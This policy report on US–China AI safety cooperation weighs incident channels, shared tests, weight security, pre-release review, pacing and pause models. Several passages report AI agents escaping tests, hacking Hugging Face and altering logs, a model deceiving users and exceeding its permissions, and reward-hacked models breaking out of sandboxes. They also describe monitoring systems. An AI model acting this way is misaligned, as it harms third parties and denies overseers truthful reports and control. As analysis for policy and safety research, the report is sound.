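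Some Americans want to link safety talks to the rivalry instead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to severely restrict trade to win a mutual one. Salib and Sheehan disagree partly because they want different things. Officials can compare testing methods without threatening anyone, but a government seems much less likely to slow its AI industry unless it gets something in return or fears something worse.

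### Dialogues outside government

Unofficial meetings have come closest to keeping AI safety talks separate from the rivalry. Diplomats call a meeting of nongovernmental experts "Track II", and one that officials attend in a private capacity "Track 1.5". Thorbecke counts a dozen such discussions on AI between Chinese and Western groups since 2023.

The oldest of the main channels links the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, with Tsinghua University. According to Yaqi Li in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), it began in October 2019 and has held twelve rounds through a pandemic, a trade war, a crisis over Taiwan and two changes of American president. Its participants produced a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, and updated it in January 2026. The International Dialogues on AI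 Safety, which produced the 2024 red lines, have met five times since October 2023. Li attributes the survival of these channels partly to how they are funded. Private foundations pay for the Brookings meetings, whereas climate cooperation depended on presidents and their envoys and shrank when the first Trump administration withdrew its support.

The same independence limits their influence. In the United States, the experts who attend the dialogues and the analysts who brief Congress belong to largely separate professional circles, and there is no procedure for adopting the glossary's definitions in government standards. Chinese participants are closer to the state, which gives them more influence at home but leaves foreigners unsure whether they are hearing a scholar's own opinion. Six months after the scientists in Beijing proposed a red line against self-replicating AI, China's first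 safety framework warned of it. The scientists may have influenced the framework, but the timing alone does not prove it.

The long survival of these meetings is also weaker evidence than it seems that safety talks can be kept separate from the rivalry, because neither government had much to gain by ending discussions that could not restrict anyone's models. Governments would be more tempted to suspend an official channel that had that power. Even the unofficial meetings are under strain. Xiao reports that American and Chinese researchers have fewer chances to meet, and wants venues in third countries where they can disagree openly without worrying that attending will make later travel harder.

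### Safety as a pretext

Separating safety talks from the rivalry assumes that officials on each side will take the other's safety proposals at face value, and many people in both countries do not. Chinese skeptics suspect that American safety proposals are a way to contain China. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) accused the company of advising the US government on how to contain Chinese AI. On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster that often signals official thinking, published *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026), or "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". The article said that the controls Washington proposes would make China accept an order that American companies had helped to define. Chinese experts quoted in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real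 conflict* (2026) went further, saying that Americans who want a slowdown and Americans who reject one both aim to hold China back.

Others in China fear that sharing safety data is a ruse to obtain Chinese technology, according to The Economist. Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told the magazine that Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a technologically superior partner, partly because of the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century. In a widely read blog post, translated in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could be trusted to supply the most advanced AI cheaply to everyone. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai reports a suspicion that Anthropic timed its call for a slowdown to help its planned stock market listing.

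The best evidence for the Chinese view is the essay that Amodei published on 12 September. He argued for a global slowdown, but also for keeping the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, because a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". A person could sincerely believe both things, but someone who only wanted to hold China back could have written the same essay. China's Foreign Ministry answered that such talk would disrupt global AI governance, according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

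The loudest American critic is President Trump, who on the day of that reply called the campaign for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Qi reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the country could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge over China, and that the companies could regulate themselves. American diplomats who remember the climate talks worry that Beijing uses dialogue as a political weapon.

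In reply to the Chinese suspicion, the Center for American Progress points out that Washington has recently restricted American models more than Chinese ones, since its framework for new releases exempts Chinese open-weight models. As for the American suspicion, China has been regulating its own AI companies for four years, so its officials are not just urging caution on others. Thorbecke cites figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Chinese companies have a worse record, since only five of the country's ten leading developers reported any safety test results alongside a release in the past year.

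A measure is also more credible if the people proposing it would accept it themselves. Amodei's slowdown is hard to dismiss as a trick because it would bind Anthropic, whereas his chip restrictions would bind only China. Even an equal slowdown would not fully answer Zhao's strategists, though, because the United States would still be ahead if both countries stopped advancing tomorrow.

### Where a threat ends and competition begins

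Yuyuan Tantian set two conditions for serious talks, one of which is that the two countries distinguish security threats from technological competition. It complained that Washington calls Chinese models a threat when they are simply cheaper and more open. It wanted a scientific definition that both sides could accept, instead of one announced by a single country or company. The two governments could then jointly test and restrict capabilities that might cause serious harm, and leave ordinary research and business alone. This approach comes close to the case for insulating safety talks from the rivalry. The Center for American Progress adopted it as the basis for talks and recommended starting with a narrow definition and widening it later.

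The other condition is that Washington first show that its rules bind American companies. The Center for American Progress is too generous in thinking that the United States has mostly met it, given the state investigations of OpenAI, the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 and the federal limits on American models. Much of the post concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which the writers accuse of sending users' data to the company without consent and of acting without permission. They wanted Anthropic to disclose how its software identifies users and to accept an outside audit of it. An audit of frontier risks in 2028 may not cover any of that. Chinese officials also can't check whom the federal framework binds, because the administration keeps it secret.

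The distinction is hard to apply because one model can be both a threat and a product. Chen Yixin treated Anthropic's Mythos as a threat in his September warning, though he did not allege that anyone had used it against China, according to Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026). Yet Chinese officials also ask why Anthropic will not let China use Mythos for normal purposes, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Both reactions make sense, because a model that helps a power company find and repair flaws in its software can also help an intruder break in. Americans are in a similar position with Kimi K3. Yuyuan Tantian cites reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google were negotiating to offer it on their cloud services the same summer that Bessent was talking about sanctions.

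Sorting abilities instead of whole models, as the post suggests, solves part of the problem. Neither government wants terrorists to be able to make a pathogen, so the two could agree to test for that. Hacking is much harder to agree on. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, lists dangerous uses of AI that are also useful to armies and spies, including attacks through unknown software flaws, persuasive systems that recruit informants, and disrupting an enemy's AI. He expects neither country to give up these abilities.

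Loss of control can be only partly separated from the rivalry. A tendency to deceive operators or resist shutdown is useless to the operators, so governments have no reason to compete for it and could compare tests for it fairly freely. But the tendency does serious harm only in a system capable enough to act on it. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face using the same kind of hacking skill that OpenAI was trying to measure. Both governments could call what the agents did a real threat and still refuse to limit the skill that made it possible.

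Any limit on AI hacking ability would also affect the two countries unequally. Suppose they agreed to hold back every model that could break into a well-defended network unaided, and American companies built one eight months before Chinese companies did. Until then the rule would restrain only the Americans, and critics in Washington would say that it was helping China catch up. If the rule instead applied only to models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, it would fall mostly on Chinese companies, and Beijing would call it containment.

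## Which safety measures slow AI development and which do not

Some of the measures proposed for AI safety cooperation would slow development, and others would not. A limit on hacking ability would set one country back more than the other, but an emergency telephone line would not slow either country.

A safety measure can make a country lose its lead by slowing its own developers or by revealing something that helps a rival catch up. Publishing a training method gives rivals the method without slowing anyone. A pause stops all developers but reveals little about how they build models, apart from what inspectors would learn in checking compliance.

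Eight measures come up often. They are listed here by how much contested capability each would require the two countries to give up, from least to most. The order is a rough judgement, since only a few of the measures have a track record.

| Measure | What the two sides exchange | What it does against loss of control | Cost in speed | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warnings that a system has escaped or attacked something | Speeds up containment and makes it less likely that a government mistakes an accident for an attack | Almost none | Unrepaired software flaws, details of the developer's network |
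| Shared test methods | Ways of designing tests, without the results | Helps each side find dangerous tendencies earlier | Very little | Tricks for getting the best performance out of a model |
| Published alignment research | Methods of training and monitoring models | Makes models in both countries more likely to stay within their instructions | Little beyond researchers' time | Methods that also make models more useful |
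| Protection of model weights | Security standards, but not the defences themselves | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere | Engineering work and slower access for researchers | Weak points in existing defences |
| Pre-release testing | Agreed tests, perhaps certificates | Keeps some unsafe models from the public but misses accidents inside the laboratory | Small if the model passes, weeks or more if it fails | The model itself, if foreigners test it |
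| Agreed danger thresholds | A definition of the abilities that trigger extra precautions | Brings in precautions before a dangerous model spreads | Nothing until a model crosses the line, then possibly a lot | How close each side is to the line |
| Limits on automated AI research | Promises about how far AI systems may build their successors | Keeps people involved in each step and makes sudden jumps less likely | Large, and larger the more a developer has automated | Research methods, through inspections |
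| Pause | A promise to stop frontier development for a period | Prevents more capable systems from appearing, but leaves existing ones running | All frontier progress while it lasts | Details of data centres, through inspections |

### What rivals can share without helping each other

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful criteria for judging leaks. It looks for four risks in any joint project. The work might advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere or help the rival catch up. It might also expose secrets outside AI, such as the layout of a power grid, or let a partner do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. The paper then grades four areas of work.

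| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols (written procedures and standards) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification (ways to check claims about AI systems) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations (tests of models) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
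| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols do best because standards mostly record what both sides already know. These protocols include rules for reporting incidents, standards for guarding model weights, and definitions of unacceptable risk. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and stick to risk-management procedures and incident reports.

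Even an incident report can reveal sensitive information if it is too detailed. Bucknall and colleagues want the countries to agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be to require a report, and what information goes to whom. In July, a warning that gave only the time of the escape and the agents' internet addresses would have let Chinese companies block them. Describing the software flaws the agents were using, before engineers had repaired them, would have given Beijing a way into American networks.

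But a sender can report through a channel only what it has noticed, and for the first week OpenAI would have had nothing to report. The least burdensome measure in the table therefore depends on monitoring, which is much more burdensome.

Test methods are riskier to share because good testers try to find the most a model can do, and the techniques they use to improve its performance in a test may also improve it in a product. Testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers have since added the phrase to their models' standing instructions. A precise test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for.

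Tests of a model's tendencies carry less of this risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one that the company designed after the July intrusion for Astra, its next major model. The test places tempting targets in the simulated computer system around the hardest ExploitGym tasks, to see whether a model will attack those targets instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests when its safeguards were off, while Astra never did. A Chinese laboratory could build a similar test from a short description without learning how OpenAI trained either model. But a developer who knows the test can train a model that passes it and still misbehaves elsewhere.

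The grades are the judgements of 22 researchers, all at Western institutions, and Chinese experts might grade inspections or foreign-written standards differently. The researchers considered the risks of cooperating and left its benefits for later work. One of them, Scott Singer, also co-wrote *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, so the two works' agreement that rivals can safely share procedures is not quite independent. A measure with a low grade for leaks could still slow development. For example, two governments could write down a danger threshold without revealing anything and then find that it stopped their best companies from working.

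### The precedent of nuclear locks

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear warhead without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, who rely on Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of such transfers, *Keep your enemies safer*, give two reasons why this was possible. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. RAND also concludes from the case that experts who have dealt with each other before can make later cooperation possible.

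Some AI safety measures can be shared without revealing anything about the models themselves. After July, OpenAI redesigned its research computers so that a break-in at one point would not by itself give an agent access to the internet. A Chinese engineer could copy this design without learning anything about OpenAI's models, because the protection is outside the model. Shutdown procedures and the design of isolated test environments can be shared in the same way.

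Training methods differ from locks on bombs because the same process produces a model's good behaviour and its abilities, and both are in the same weights. A method that keeps an agent to its task may also make it better at the task, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. The Americans gave up no weapons by sharing the lock, so Ding's case is a good precedent for the measures at the top of the table, but not for those at the bottom, which would have the two countries limit the technology itself.

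### Whether alignment research gives a lasting advantage

The Center for American Progress proposes that both governments publish alignment research. It argues that better alignment techniques give no country or company a long-term competitive advantage, and that keeping one secret only makes it more likely that somebody else will build an uncontrollable system. It sees benefits even if China publishes nothing in return, because Chinese companies could build American safety methods into the open-weight models that people everywhere download.

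Safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work because alignment includes getting a model to do what its users want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the first to score well with it. This standard safety technique also makes chatbots more useful, and Bucknall and colleagues cite it as an example of safety work that improves performance as a side effect. Brundage and Werner call capabilities and safety "deeply intertwined" and reject the simple rule of competing on capabilities and sharing all safety work.

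OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October 2026, shows that alignment can have commercial value. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, went ahead without asking users' permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided not to release it. A competitor that had an equally capable model and knew how to correct those faults could have been selling it in October.

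Armies and intelligence services would also have a use for the same methods. An intelligence agency wants a hacking agent that attacks only the chosen target and reports truthfully on what it did. The July agents attacked a company nobody had told them to attack, and some altered their logs. Training that prevented this behavior would also make a state's hacking agents more dependable.

The Center for American Progress can fairly reply that its claim concerns the long term. Methods spread from the leader to the follower through publication, imitation, hiring and theft. By 2023 a team at Peking University had published Safe RLHF, a variant of learning from human feedback that Bucknall and colleagues cite. The inventors of such a method eventually lose their head start, but even a temporary one can matter a great deal when the leader is only four to eight months ahead. If a rival needed six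 months to rediscover a method, keeping it secret might protect much of that lead. So the think tank is probably right that the advantage does not last, but this alone does not show that publishing has no effect on the lead.

How much of its lead a developer would give up by publishing safety research depends on what limits the companies behind it. A better paper on honesty would not help a Chinese company that is short of chips train a larger model. It would be much more useful to a company that has a powerful model but is afraid to release it. Chinese developers currently seem closer to the first situation, because they have been releasing strong models with weak safeguards, and few seem to be holding models back over problems of control. That could change if Chinese regulators became stricter, or if customers began to refuse agents that exceed their instructions.

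The case for publishing is therefore strongest for reports of how models fail, tests for deception and the general design of monitors, and weaker for detailed training recipes. Sheehan's rule of thumb favours sharing techniques that add much safety and little capability. This is sensible, but researchers have no agreed way to measure either gain and often cannot know a method's side effects until others have used it.

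### Guarding the weights and testing before release

Protecting a model's weights helps guard against loss of control because a model that cannot copy its weights cannot set itself up somewhere else. OpenAI now encrypts the copies of Astra's weights saved during training. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could work on common security standards while keeping their own defences secret. Outside inspectors might check a company's security without seeing the weights, as nuclear inspectors check safeguards.

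The standards would suit Washington better than Beijing. They would also protect American models against theft, which is one way followers catch up, and Chinese companies that publish their weights would have to stop doing so for any model the standards covered. This conflict of interest may be shrinking. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes China as moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, with access only for approved users.

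MacCarthy's main proposal is a review of models before release. A neutral body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test models against them and issue certificates. The scheme would cover open-weight models, because sites such as Hugging Face would have to check that foreign ones had passed before hosting them. China could set up a similar scheme or use the American results. MacCarthy thinks Chinese officials could easily adapt their existing reviews of political content to safety.

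A review before release would not have caught the July intrusion, because it began inside OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI has since moved one check earlier, so a poor result on an alignment test can now block a model from internal use. A treaty that required the same would need to cover experiments inside private laboratories, which governments would find far more intrusive than certifying finished models.

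### What precautions cost in 2026

Companies have already lost time to ordinary precautions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest account. After the intrusion, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its newest models for two weeks. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could resume. Its largest planned training run did not restart until 28 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents.

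Monitoring uses computing power for as long as a model runs. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step as it generates text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that are slower and use more computing. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires additional computing equal to roughly 20 percent of the computing it monitors. If monitored work took up half of a company's computing, monitoring would therefore add about a tenth to the company's total.

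These delays are noticeable but not crippling. Two weeks is 6 to 12 percent of an American lead of four to eight months, and OpenAI lost less than that because smaller-scale work continued. Some of the lost time went to a one-time rebuilding of systems that should have been more secure to begin with. Still, a competitor that does not slow down gains ground. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough to continue without slowing.

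On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company chose instead to work on the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable. It gave up sales and whatever it might have learned from users, but kept what it had learned from building the model.

The American government had also imposed a delay in June. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export control law to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. To comply, the company shut both models down for every customer. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*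 reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. Customers got their access back the next day.

The government was concerned about misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the government had apparently learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws it found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to such workarounds, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point does not depend on its motives. A test costs little to run,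 but how much it slows a developer depends on the pass mark. If officials set a pass mark that no current model can reach, the test in effect bans new releases.

Neither the June order nor OpenAI's September decision stopped anyone from training models. When a country withholds a model from the public, its laboratories still have the model and its intelligence services might be able to use it. A rule that restricts releases therefore reduces companies' sales but leaves much of the military competition unaffected. That makes the rule easier for governments to accept, but it does less to protect against a system that escapes before release.

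### Thresholds, limits on automated research and a pause

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking triggers extra precautions for any model that meets it. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August the company told Axios that it could not rule out such abilities in Astra, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold but that new safeguards made it safe enough to release, with the most advanced hacking functions restricted at first to a small group of testers.

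Crossing the threshold delayed OpenAI by some weeks but did not stop the model. Two governments might write a similar rule, or a much harsher one that banned further training after the threshold was crossed until both were satisfied. Both rules could define the threshold the same way, so negotiators who agreed only on the definition would still have to settle the harder question of what must happen once it is crossed. OpenAI favours compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", but that leaves open who would decide.

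Limits on automated AI research affect the competition more directly. Suppose that automation doubles one laboratory's speed and increases another's by only 10 percent. A complete ban would halve the first laboratory's speed and cut the second's by about 9 percent. The country that has automated more, probably the one in the lead, would therefore lose more from the ban. The 1,300 employees of AI companies who asked Washington to support pacing this kind of work did not specify a mechanism.

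Such a limit could also slow safety work. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and considers this crucial for its safeguards to keep up. A ban on all research by AI systems would stop that work. A ban that exempted safety research would require someone to decide which research counts as safety, but many of the methods that make a model reliable also make it more useful.

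A pause on training new models would slow AI development the most, and it would not remove the risks from existing ones. The models that attacked Hugging Face already existed, and a pause would have left them running in their badly isolated tests. Developers would still need monitoring and secure test environments during a pause. It would keep more capable models from appearing while researchers worked on how to control them, but whether that time is essential is a separate question. A pause would also need verification, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and vulnerabilities.

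### How much of the risk the cheap measures could remove

Most of the measures that would prevent accidents like those of 2026 might not slow AI development. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it had left off would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. Better isolation and closer monitoring would have helped too. None of these steps requires a model to be less capable, and each country can take them without waiting for the other.

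The evidence is weaker for a system trying to get past its safeguards. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well then and badly elsewhere. OpenAI concedes that its monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable. Alignment gains can also disappear between versions. On 1 September the company called Astra its most aligned model to date, but by the end of the month it had rejected the next version for deceiving users and exceeding its permissions, two of the faults it had been working to remove. The company's tests caught the problem, which supports testing, but they could detect only behaviour the model showed while being tested.

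Nobody has measured how the total risk divides between careless accidents and systems that resist control, so the effect of measures that barely slow development is a matter of judgement. In the earlier illustration, the two countries together faced a risk of about 6 percent. Suppose these measures removed three quarters of the risk from carelessness but only a tenth of the risk from resistant systems. The total would fall to 2.8 percent if carelessness accounted for 4 of the 6 points, but only to 4.1 percent if it accounted for 2. The second division is probably nearer the truth for the worst outcomes, because people can usually shut down a system that does not resist. It also becomes more likely as models improve, since a system has to be very capable before its resistance matters.

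## Why reducing the risk may require a slower frontier

The measures that barely slow development offer little protection against a system that works against its own safeguards. Nobody yet knows how to train a very capable system to reliably accept human control. Advocates of a slower frontier think researchers could learn how, but doubt they will in time if capability keeps advancing at its present speed.

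### The argument from time

Safety research is hard to hurry because each stage depends on the one before. Researchers have to notice how a model misbehaves, find out why, change its training, and check that it also behaves well in situations the training did not cover. Anthropic fell behind on this work in spring 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Developers train models on simulated tasks called environments, and Anthropic was producing them faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using, including broken tasks and rewards models could earn by cheating.

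To learn what such faults could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy an automated grader. Before this training, the same model misbehaved far less. The month of checking therefore probably prevented some harm, but it missed some faults, which Anthropic suspects contributed to the break-ins it reported in July.

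AI capability is growing much faster than this kind of checking. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimates the longest tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by how long a skilled person takes. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour. By November 2026 the best public models managed up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, and METR estimated that the limit was doubling about every 3.6 months, or rising about tenfold in a year.

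Most of METR's tasks involve software, so the acceleration may be narrower than the figure suggests. Epoch AI finds it mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can therefore train models by reward on a large scale. This kind of training doesn't help safety researchers much, because no program can easily score whether a model would still behave well if it thought nobody was watching.

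AI is also starting to do the work of building its successors. Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a small AI training program run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude made it about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and about 52 times as fast by April 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 days of research work for every day of human work.

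Faster capability research would matter less if safety research sped up equally. Suppose AI makes capability research four times as fast but safety research only twice as fast. Developers would then make a year's worth of progress in three months, while safety researchers would do only six months' worth of work. They would have done half as much work as before when each new level of capability arrived. Slowing capability development would give them the missing time, which a company cannot easily make up for with more money or chips.

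The gap may open more slowly than the companies' figures imply. Anthropic's engineers were adopting eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain and that human code review has become a bottleneck. Shortages of chips or electricity could also slow progress, which would give safety researchers extra time without any agreement. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the trends it measures has flattened.

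The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of internet policy researchers, says its work challenges the claim that self-improving AI software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. The argument for more time doesn't depend on that claim. It requires only that systems become capable of doing great damage before people know how to control them.

### What the companies have asked for

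On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* later put the number above 1,290. Signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

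The signatories wrote that leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Because competitive pressure makes each company and country unwilling to slow down alone, the signatories wanted governments and companies to have the option later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

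The statement doesn't define the frontier or specify what would trigger a slowdown, how fast development should then go, who would decide, or when normal development would resume. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defined pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or across the world, build AI above a specified level of capability. Applying this definition requires an agreed way to measure capability, which is already difficult for hacking alone. The gaps are understandable because the signatories were asking for work on such problems, but people with very different slowdowns in mind could sign the same text.

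Anthropic had gone a little further in June, writing that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that everyone could verify. It thought a pause by one company would accomplish much less, mainly changing who was in the lead. Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause would have to specify what starts it, what ends it, and who judges whether those conditions have been met, but it did not propose answers.

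At the end of August, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". It distinguished this from pacing within one company, which means putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Anthropic had already done some pacing within the company, pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks and, in the spring, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Pacing the whole industry requires government involvement, partly because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products may break antitrust law.

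Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the companies' pauses but wanted predictable and verifiable pacing instead of separate decisions by each company. He also told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls and should use the extra time to build them. A company that stopped training for a year would likewise gain little if it did no safety research in that time.

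OpenAI's most direct statement came from its chief scientist, in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI directs its own research towards self-improvement because a company cannot otherwise stay at the frontier, but that greatly speeding up this research may not be right for the research community as a whole. OpenAI is therefore adding to the competitive pressure that Pachocki wants governments to relieve.

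Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the company's policy in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, and that developers who cannot meet a safety standard without slowing down should slow down. But OpenAI also aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune, it would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Lehane says such systems would work under people, so the policy depends on how much supervision makes the work no longer autonomous, which OpenAI has not specified.

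The people who signed these texts know more than almost anyone about what their models can do, and a slowdown would cost their employers sales, so their concern is worth taking seriously. But it is weaker evidence that they would accept a particular limit, since none of them has yet named one.

### Putting numbers on the value of time

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turns the argument from time into an equation in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Gan starts from the chance, in any given month, of a catastrophic failure or loss of control, and divides it into two parts. The first is the danger of having a model of a certain ability in use, which continues even if nobody trains anything new. The second is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both:

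danger per month = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger from existing models, k is the danger of adding one unit of capability, v is how many units developers add per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. As S grows, e^(−S) shrinks towards zero. During a pause v is zero, so the danger from new training disappears. The danger from existing models remains but falls as researchers learn more.

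In Gan's example, a year of safety research at the normal rate adds 1.03 to S. Since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, every later danger is 36 percent as large as it would have been. The period Gan studies begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and, at full speed, ends 18 months later, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge is most valuable near the end of this period, because three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

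In Gan's model, a single country developing at full speed has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over those 18 months. The chance is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly dangers, so 75 percent corresponds to an H of 1.39. If the country instead pauses for a year at the start, continues ordinary safety research, and gains no compute in the meantime, H is multiplied by 0.36 and falls to 0.50. Existing models add a little danger during the pause, which brings H to about 0.51 and the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent.

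Gan then considers two countries racing, with the follower six months behind. The chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both develop at full speed. If both pause for 12 months before resuming, it falls to 27 percent. The reduction is larger than in the one-country example, mainly because the leader moves its capability-research compute to safety research, which roughly doubles how fast it learns. A 24-month pause lowers the risk to 7 percent and a 36-month pause to 2.3 percent, so each extra year reduces the risk by less than the one before.

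As Gan says, these results come from a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The 18 months and the 75 percent are from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. That group also judged that strict regulation, with outside assessors estimating each company's risk and the government capping it, could reduce the 75 percent to about 40. Gan assumed that a year's pause would have the same effect and calculated how productive safety research would have to be for that to happen, so the 0.36 is not evidence that a year of research removes 64 percent of the danger. If a year removed only 20 percent, the same calculation would show the single country's pause lowering its risk from 75 percent to about 68.

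The 27 percent also depends on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish the race removes the danger for both, for example by using its advanced AI to stop the other's systems from doing harm. Without this assumption, the 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 7 percent, because the second country continues through the most dangerous stage. Believers in the dominance doctrine would find the assumption natural, but anyone who doubts that the winner could protect the whole world should expect much less from a pause that ends with both countries racing again.

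The follower's own safety work would help in either case. Gan assumes that the follower learns at half the leader's normal rate. If the two countries agreed to do equal safety research during a 12-month pause, the remaining risk would fall by a further 22 percent, from 27 percent to about 21 percent.

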